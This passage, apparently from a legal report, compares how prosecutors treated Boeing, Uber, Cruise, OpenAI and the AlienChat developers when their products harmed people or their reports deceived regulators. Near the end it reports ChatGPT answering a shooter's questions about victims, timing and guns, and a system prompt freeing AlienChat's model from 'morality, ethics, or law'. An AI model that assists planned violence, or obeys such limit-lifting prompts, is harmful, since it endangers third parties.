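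One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots needed. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing told the airworthiness staff about the wider use of MCAS but did not tell the training group.

Boeing wanted a training level that pilots could complete in a few hours on a tablet, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines a great deal and made the aircraft harder to sell. A House of Representatives investigation later found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose the cheaper level, still believing that MCAS worked only in extreme turns.

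Three months later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, was flying a simulator when MCAS seemed to start at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted in the agreement that the two pilots then kept the change from the training group, and that one of them twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report. The report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS. Airlines based their manuals on the report, so their pilots did not know MCAS existed.

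On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

### The Boeing case from 2021 to 2026

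In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines whose aircraft had been grounded. The victims' families received $500 million, and the fine was $243.6 million.

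A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. At his trial, Stacey Klein, the FAA official who had worked with him, testified that he had lied to her about when MCAS could activate. According to the Star-Telegram, his lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that his message was a complaint about the simulator. The jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. He was the only person prosecutors had charged. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* reports that aviation experts had long considered him a fall guy. It also describes a presentation the defence had ready but did not need, in which an FAA test pilot blamed the crashes on bad engineering.

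In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor.

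The Trump administration then dropped the demand for a guilty plea. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement (Richer, *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department*, 2025). It required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families and another $243.6 million in fines (Free Malaysia Today, *Crash victims’ families appeal US judge’s decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2025). The agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, and prosecutors would drop the charge.

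O'Connor let the government drop the case on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with many of the families' criticisms. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Forkner's acquittal did not change O'Connor's view, because Forkner had mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for the whole company's failings. But under the case law, a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with it, and O'Connor found no bad faith.

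The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the government had respected their right to be consulted on the 2025 agreement and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. It also ruled that Boeing's breach of the 2021 agreement had made any challenge to that agreement moot. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction over the MAX, though prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaches the 2025 agreement.

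### Why prosecutors charged deceit

In a 2024 filing, the Justice Department called conspiracy to defraud the "most serious readily provable offense" in the Boeing case. To prove it, prosecutors must show that at least two people agreed to obstruct a government agency's work by dishonest means and that one of them acted on the agreement. They do not have to prove that anyone lost money or was injured. Prosecutors had the pilots' messages as evidence, and Boeing was legally responsible for what the pilots did in their jobs.

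A homicide case would have been much harder. The federal manslaughter statute applies mainly on federal property and at sea, and these were foreign airliners that crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. State prosecutors might have had jurisdiction over decisions made at Boeing's offices in Washington State, but they would have had to prove that particular managers knew of a serious risk and ignored it. They would also have had to prove that those decisions caused the deaths. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including the airline's maintenance, and Boeing's lawyers would have blamed the factors that Boeing wasn't responsible for.

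The FAA's approval would also have helped Boeing in a homicide trial, as evidence of due care, but it helps the prosecution in a fraud trial. The deceit was meant to obtain the FAA's training decision, so the more the FAA relied on what Boeing told it, the stronger the fraud case.

The deaths still affected the proceedings. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that the relatives were crime victims because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The Fifth Circuit later described pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS as the cause of the crashes. O'Connor also wrote that Boeing's crime "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in US history". But the 2022 ruling decided only who had the right to be heard and consulted, and prosecutors never had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that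 the deceit killed anyone.

### What the fraud charge left out

The charge covered what two pilots hid from one office of the FAA, but not the decision to let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor, or the pressure from managers to avoid simulator training. The victims' families tried to widen the official account in *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024), which adds their own facts to the 55 that Boeing and the government had agreed on.

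Fraud law can also put the blame on the wrong people. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider use of MCAS, so the people who had extended the system had not deceived anyone about that. The charge was instead about the technical pilots, who had not designed the system. The 2021 agreement counted Boeing's openness with the airworthiness staff as one reason the company did not need an independent monitor.

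Prosecutors based the $243.6 million fine on the money Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the amount would have been the same if neither aircraft had crashed. Courts have dealt with the deaths in civil cases. An Illinois federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

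### Boeing employees working for the FAA

Under delegated certification, federal law lets a manufacturer's own staff carry out some of the FAA's approval checks on an airliner. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has certified on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet federal standards. Boeing selects and pays these employees, which creates a conflict of interest. Private auditors of AI models, discussed later, raise a similar problem.

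In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its final report on the MAX. It blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". It cited a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

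The best defence of delegation is that the people who understand an aircraft best work for the company that builds it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, it would have to hire many of them from the manufacturers, and their knowledge would go out of date once they stopped designing aircraft. Republican members of the committee did not endorse the report, arguing that expert reviews had recommended improving the system, not abolishing it.

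The Boeing case is also weaker evidence against delegation than it seems. The FAA's own staff made the training decision, and Boeing was still able to mislead them because they depended on the company for information about MCAS. A regulator that did all its own checks would have the same problem wherever the firm knew more than it did. Congress kept delegation in a law of December 2020, but it gave the FAA the power to approve or reject each employee a manufacturer chooses to act for the agency. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

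### Whether the FAA was captured

The classic theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A regulation worth millions to a few firms may cost each voter a few dollars, so the firms have good reason to organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while voters hardly notice. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. He found that limits tended to be looser where there were many farmers, who relied on trucks, and stricter where railways competed strongly with trucks.

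Stigler was mostly explaining rules that protect firms from competition. Aircraft makers also benefit from strict safety rules, since few people would fly if aircraft crashed often. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars diagnose capture too readily, and want evidence that the industry intended to bend the rules away from the public interest and succeeded.

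Some of the evidence about the FAA meets this test. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and laws passed in 2012 and 2018 required the agency to make fuller use of it. It is also evidence of capture that managers overruled specialists, unless the managers had good technical reasons. The missing reports about the simulator test are harder to classify, because an agency that is not told about a problem can approve a dangerous design without favouring anyone.

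The deceit is evidence that neither company had fully captured its regulator. Boeing would have had no reason to hide MCAS if officials would have approved the cheaper training anyway. Volkswagen needed its software because the EPA would have refused to certify cars that it knew broke the emissions limits. Fraud prosecutions therefore reach companies whose regulators might have refused them, but a company that has fully captured its regulator can get the same approval without lying.

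### When the regulator knows and approves anyway

If Boeing had described the new version of MCAS to the training group, and the group's officials, under pressure from their managers, had still chosen the cheaper training and left MCAS out of the manuals, the pilots would have known just as little and the same crashes could have followed. But Boeing would not have deceived the FAA, so prosecutors could not have charged it with conspiracy to defraud. Forkner's defence made a related argument. Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by his lawyers, includes the point that the FAA knew about the change.

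After the Lion Air crash, the FAA learned how widely MCAS could act and ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came about three months later. Boeing admitted that one of its pilots had misled the FAA after the first crash about what he had known earlier, but the FAA had the main facts about the danger when it decided not to ground the aircraft.

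In such a case, the prosecutor can bring a bribery charge if somebody paid an official. Otherwise the prosecutor has to prove homicide or a similar crime, and the company can argue that the agency had the same information and judged the risk acceptable. That is strong evidence that the company took care, but it does little to protect an engineer who thought the agency was making a terrible mistake. EU law now also allows a court to disregard a polluter's permit if it obviously breaks the law, but this rule does not apply to aircraft.

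Volkswagen's later experience suggests that civil courts may give an informed approval less weight. After the scandal, the German authority approved new software for the affected cars, knowing that it reduced some emission controls outside a range of moderate temperatures. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that software of this kind is normally illegal. In August 2025 it ruled that a manufacturer cannot avoid compensating buyers by pointing to the authority's approval. A criminal court would probably be more lenient, because fraud requires intent, and a manager who had explained the software to the authority before approval could argue with some justification that he had not meant to deceive anyone.

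## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and the British licensing law

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems that already operate under permits. Some have killed or seriously injured people, so they show how prosecutors treat an AI developer after an accident. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors cleared the company and charged the person in the driving seat. After a driverless taxi injured a woman in San Francisco in 2023, prosecutors charged its operator, Cruise, with filing a false report, much as they had charged Volkswagen and Boeing with deceit. Britain has since passed a law that makes such a falsehood a more serious crime if someone later dies, but most of the law is not yet in force.

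### What California licenses

Two California agencies license driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test its cars on public roads and, later, deploy them commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company needs a DMV deployment permit before it can join the commission's own deployment programmes. Companies that want to carry passengers without a driver must also submit a plan for protecting those passengers.

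California's DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles, as the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car appear to break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must report more data on collisions, system failures and immobilised cars.

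Each permit allows an otherwise banned activity, but no California statute treats a permit holder as having complied with the laws on homicide and injury. Neither permit therefore works like the permit shield in the Clean Water Act.

### Elaine Herzberg and the Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving to "reduce the potential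 for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019), and relied on the safety driver to step in.

Uber had no permit for these tests because Arizona did not require one for a car with a person at the wheel. Governor Doug Ducey had encouraged companies to test there. California did require a testing permit, and in December 2016 its DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company refused to apply for one. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona.

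Uber's tests were lawful because Arizona did not require a permit, but this also meant Uber had no official decision to cite. No Arizona agency had examined the choice to switch off the emergency braking and accepted the risk. Federal investigators later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

Herzberg died in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the case to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), told them in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons and did not mention Arizona's testing rules. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County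 for further review.

One possible reason is causation. Bo argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that programmers' criminal responsibility depends on whether they could understand and foresee the risk, and whether preventing it was part of their job. A programmer may not be able to foresee an error caused by mislabelled training data, but a badly designed algorithm is easier to blame on its designers. Uber's decision about the brakes was deliberate, so its engineers could hardly call the result unforeseeable. But Uber had put Vasquez in the car to catch what the software missed, and its lawyers could have argued that her inattention was the real cause of the death.

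In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because federal investigators had faulted both Vasquez and Uber, Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to blame the users of autonomous vehicles and overlook the developers. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

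### Cruise: the injury and the report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission from both California agencies. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing against a red light, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled (Local News Matters, 2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

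The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that was required to cover what happened after the crash, but it also left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written report, even in a follow-up ten days after the crash.

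The DMV said it had also seen only the part of the video before the dragging and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's authorisation.

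In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Like Boeing in 2021, Cruise admitted responsibility and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It had to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating internally, publishing the findings and making sure the employees it held responsible no longer worked there. They charged no individuals.

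Prosecutors have not explained why the charge did not cover the injury, but a case against the company over it would have been difficult. The car had no safety driver to blame, and a human driver had caused the first collision. Cruise's software caused the dragging, but pulling over after a crash is usually safe. A prosecutor would have had to show that particular people at Cruise knew, or should have known, that the car might pull over with someone underneath it. The false report was much easier to prove, because prosecutors could compare it with the company's own video.

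Cruise's two state permits were valid at the time of the crash, but they did not affect the federal charge, which was about deceiving NHTSA about the crash afterwards. NHTSA does not license driverless taxis or approve new car models before sale, so Cruise had no need to deceive it to get a permit, as Volkswagen had done with the EPA. A regulator that issues no permits can therefore still be the victim of this crime, provided that companies have to report to it. This matters for AI developers, who may have to report on their models even in places where nobody approves the models' release.

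Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fine did. The company stopped all its driverless cars nationwide within days of the DMV's decision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The British licence and its crimes

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches criminal duties to the licence. The government must authorise a car before it may drive itself. The car must be able to travel without anyone monitoring it, to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Ministers must set out principles for judging safety, and these must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

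Under the Act, every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. If nobody in the car is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits even one traffic offence.

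Under section 24, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its cars, or fails to provide safety information it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the car is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. The company has a defence only if it proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

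Individuals can be guilty too. The company has to nominate a person responsible for the information, and that person is also guilty if the company is, unless they can prove they were diligent. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to fourteen years if a death or serious injury follows. Suppose a company's tests show that its cars often fail to detect pedestrians in dark clothes when it rains. The company leaves this result out of its application, and one of the cars later kills a pedestrian on a wet night. The missing result would have revealed a heightened risk of this kind of accident, so the company is guilty of the more serious offence. If the car had hit a cyclist in bright sunshine, only section 24 would apply.

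This offence solves some of the problems that prosecutors faced in the Boeing case, where the fraud charge had no formal connection to the deaths. A British prosecutor would not have to prove that the government would have refused the authorisation if it had known the truth, or find the engineer who made the fatal mistake. The company can still escape liability under section 25 by proving that its falsehood no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the accident.

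Filing the Cruise report would probably have been a crime under section 24 even if the company had left out the dragging only through carelessness, although it could have tried to prove due diligence. Section 25 would not have covered the woman's injuries, because Cruise filed the report after the crash. That section could have applied if another Cruise car had later dragged someone while NHTSA still lacked an accurate account.

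A company that tells the government everything commits neither offence, even if its car turns out to be dangerous. If officials had seen the test results about dark clothes and authorised the car anyway, prosecutors would have to rely on the general law, such as corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of the company's duty of care. The Act does not exempt the company from that charge, but the company could use the authorisation as evidence that it had taken care.

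Liability for one offence under the Act depends on the permit. It is a crime to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. An operator that knowingly runs its cars after its licence has expired could face this charge over a fatal crash. It would not have committed this offence if the licence had been valid and the authorised feature engaged.

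### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the "user-in-charge" immunity from offences arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge is a person who is in an authorised car and in a position to control it while it drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. It does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked illegally, or using the self-driving feature where it is not authorised after tampering with the car. A drunk person in the driving seat can still be guilty of an offence, because the immunity covers how the car is driven, not the person's condition.

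The Act also contains a form of reliance defence. If the government suspends a car's authorisation and the person in it could not reasonably be expected to know, the immunity continues.

The British immunity is easier to justify than the one Italy granted at Taranto, because it protects a person who does not control the danger, while Italy protected the people who did. But suppose an authorised car turns across the path of a motorcyclist in plain view and kills him. A human driver who did this could go to prison for causing death by careless driving. The person in the self-driving car is immune, and the company is not the driver, so nobody has committed a crime unless the company hid something or was grossly negligent.

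The best argument for accepting this gap is that a software mistake can affect every car of the same type, so suspending the authorisation or requiring a fix protects more people than convicting one person. That protection depends on the regulator acting promptly. A regulator captured by the industry, or worried about losing an industry it worked to attract, might leave the cars on the road, and the victim's family could not rely on a prosecution instead.

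### What is in force in December 2026

Neither the safety-information offences nor the immunity applies yet. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and its consultation on a draft closed only on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system.

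Some parts of the Act are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the existing crimes of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have also covered software. On 15 May, a permit scheme for automated passenger services began, though without its civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The permits exempt operators from some taxi and bus rules. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

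In London, the national government issues the passenger permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it wants the city to take over the power entirely. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September without using the new scheme. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so each car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. If one of these drivers looked at a phone and the car killed a pedestrian, the driver would be in much the same legal position as Vasquez in Arizona.

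### Whether a permit ever prevented a charge

Prosecutors in the two American cases did not cite a valid permit as their reason for not charging the company with causing harm. Uber had no permit, and federal prosecutors did not mention Cruise's two permits when they announced its settlement. This is weak evidence about how much a permit would protect a company, because prosecutors rarely explain why they bring no charge, and approval by two agencies may make prosecutors less confident of proving negligence.

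What the companies told officials mattered more. Uber's car killed someone, but the company faced no charge and, as far as the investigations showed, deceived nobody about the crash. Cruise's car injured someone who survived, and the company faced a criminal charge because it left information out of its report. A developer that looked only at these two cases would conclude that it should report accurately, but would learn little about how safe its system has to be to avoid prosecution.

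## Criminal cases against chatbot makers in Florida and Shanghai

OpenAI had no permit for ChatGPT when a gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, because no American agency approved chatbots before their release. Cruise, by contrast, held two state permits when its car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The man accused of the Florida shooting had asked ChatGPT about guns and crowds that morning, and a year later the state opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. A Shanghai court has already convicted the makers of a companion chatbot, who were required to assess its safety and file it with the authorities but did neither.

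### The Florida investigation

Phoenix Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial will begin on 8 June 2027, eight months later than planned, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Caputo (2026), in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*, describes more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. For most of the year before the shooting, Ikner used ChatGPT as a confidant, asking whether he looked fat or ugly and telling it that he felt worthless. On the day of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to an attack at the university, how many victims it takes to attract national coverage, when the student union was busiest and how to handle his guns. ChatGPT answered his questions about victims,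 timing and guns. He asked his last question three minutes before the shooting.

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the criminal investigation. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the records the office demanded. They include OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, and the dates of any changes between March 2024 and April 2026. The office also demanded charts of OpenAI's managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who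 worked on ChatGPT. According to Caputo, a second subpoena was to cover Ikner's account.

OpenAI denied any responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity, and that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). In civil suits over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

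Uthmeier widened the investigation after learning that the suspect in the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students had also used ChatGPT. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court, alleging that they had misrepresented the chatbot's safety. In September he asked the court in that case to stop OpenAI's development work, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). As of 8 September, his office described the criminal investigation as ongoing and had announced no charges against the company.

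### Why ChatGPT cannot be an accomplice

Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires that the person consciously intended the criminal act to be done and said or did something that was meant to help and did help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that an AI system cannot meet this standard because the law treats it as software or property, with no legal personhood, no capacity to act and no mind that could be guilty.

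In a British case from December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not focus on the liability of Replika's maker. English law sets a low bar for encouragement by a human. Krook cites a 1997 appeal ruling that a husband's reply of "oh goody" to a man who says he will kill the husband's wife could be enough. The chatbot's words may therefore count as encouragement, although no human meant them.

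Uthmeier's comparison with a person is also weaker than it sounds. A shop assistant who explains a safety catch to a customer who later shoots someone commits no crime unless the assistant knew about the plan and wanted it to succeed. A person who suspects something and keeps answering questions is careless or callous, but not an accomplice. The comparison is tempting because someone who had read all of Ikner's messages that morning would have had good reason to call the police.

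### Who at OpenAI could be at fault

The prosecutor therefore has to show that a person at the company had a criminal purpose. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting, so the prosecutor would have to infer that purpose from how the company ran its service. American prosecutors did this with Backpage, a classified-advertising site known for prostitution. According to Just Security, Backpage's staff edited advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and limited the number of child-exploitation reports they sent to the national centre that collects them. Two officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. Their help was detailed and useful mainly to criminals, and they had built the business around it.

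OpenAI's case differs on at least two of these points. The company offered Ikner the same service as hundreds of millions of other people, and most people who ask when a student union is busiest want to avoid the crowd. The answers about the guns were specific, which helps the prosecutor a little. But OpenAI's employees did not write them, and no public evidence shows that any employee read Ikner's messages before the attack.

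Recklessness is a more promising theory. Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, which does not require intent to kill. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder and manslaughter after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. The jury heard that people had warned her repeatedly and that the dogs had threatened people or other animals about thirty times, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. Florida is probably using its subpoenas to look for similar warnings. If OpenAI's managers had reports that ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and put off a fix, their position would be more like Knoller's. Knowing only in general that criminals use chatbots would not be enough.

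The prosecutor would also have to show that the negligence caused the deaths. OpenAI will say that Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine. Uthmeier has a better argument that the warning signs in the messages should have led the company to alert the police. But that argument requires a legal duty to act, and OpenAI denies that it had one.

An agency standard would have helped both the prosecutor and OpenAI. If a regulator had required chatbot companies to report credible threats of violence within an hour and OpenAI had ignored the rule, the prosecutor could have pointed to a duty and a breach of it. If the regulator had reviewed and accepted OpenAI's threat policy, the company would have had good evidence of care. The Florida case had no such rule or approval, so jurors would have to decide for themselves how closely a company should monitor its users' conversations,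 and a company has little idea in advance what they will conclude.

### The AlienChat convictions

In May 2023 a Shanghai company launched AlienChat, a companion app that connected users to a foreign language model. By April 2024, when police detained the two developers, it had 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to Cao (2026) in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit.

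The evidence was mostly chat records and the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before users start chatting. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, from 141 users, as obscene. The prompts allowed explicit sexual content and said the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court took this wording as proof of intent. According to Cao, the court also found that the model would not have kept producing such content if the developers had not repeatedly modified the prompts.

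Zhou Xiaoyang, who represents the developer the press calls Wang, says that his client wanted a livelier companion and did not set out to make a pornographic one. He argues that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) quotes his further argument that the conversations were private, that users had steered them, and that it was hard to say whom they had harmed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the appeal on 14 January 2026 and then postponed it to obtain expert opinions, so the convictions were not yet final. Zhou wants the experts to test whether the same prompts always lead to obscene replies. A result in Wang's favour would weaken the finding about causation but help him less on intent, because the prompt shows what he was prepared to allow.

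### What the missing filing proved

AlienChat had not passed the security assessment that China requires, and its makers had not filed it with the cybersecurity authorities. Both requirements came from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which China published in July 2023 and brought into force that August. Zhou pointed out that the app was already running by then. The court answered that the two men worked in the industry and knew about the measures, yet met neither requirement in the months before their arrest. It also found that their review system checked only the background stories of the app's characters, not the conversations.

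The developers were charged under Article 363 of the Criminal Law, on producing or disseminating obscene material for profit, according to HaystackID, a legal-technology company. That article applies whether or not the accused has filed anything, so the missing filing was not itself the crime. The court used the failure to file as evidence that the developers knew their duties and disregarded them. If the prompts had been innocent and the obscene replies rare, the missing filing alone would probably have led to an administrative penalty.

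Article 9 of the measures mattered more. It makes a provider responsible, as a producer, for what its service generates. Prosecutors had charged the men with disseminating obscene material, although each user saw only their own chat. The court accepted that the chats lacked the character of dissemination and relied on Article 9 to convict the men of producing obscene material instead. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects that developers supply a tool and at most help users, and that it is odd to punish helpers when nobody has charged the users. The Florida prosecutor faces the same problem of complicity, which the Shanghai court avoided by using Article 9 to treat the developers as the main offenders. Florida has no equivalent rule, and its case is harder in any event, because the crime there was a shooting and the chatbot's words were lawful in themselves.

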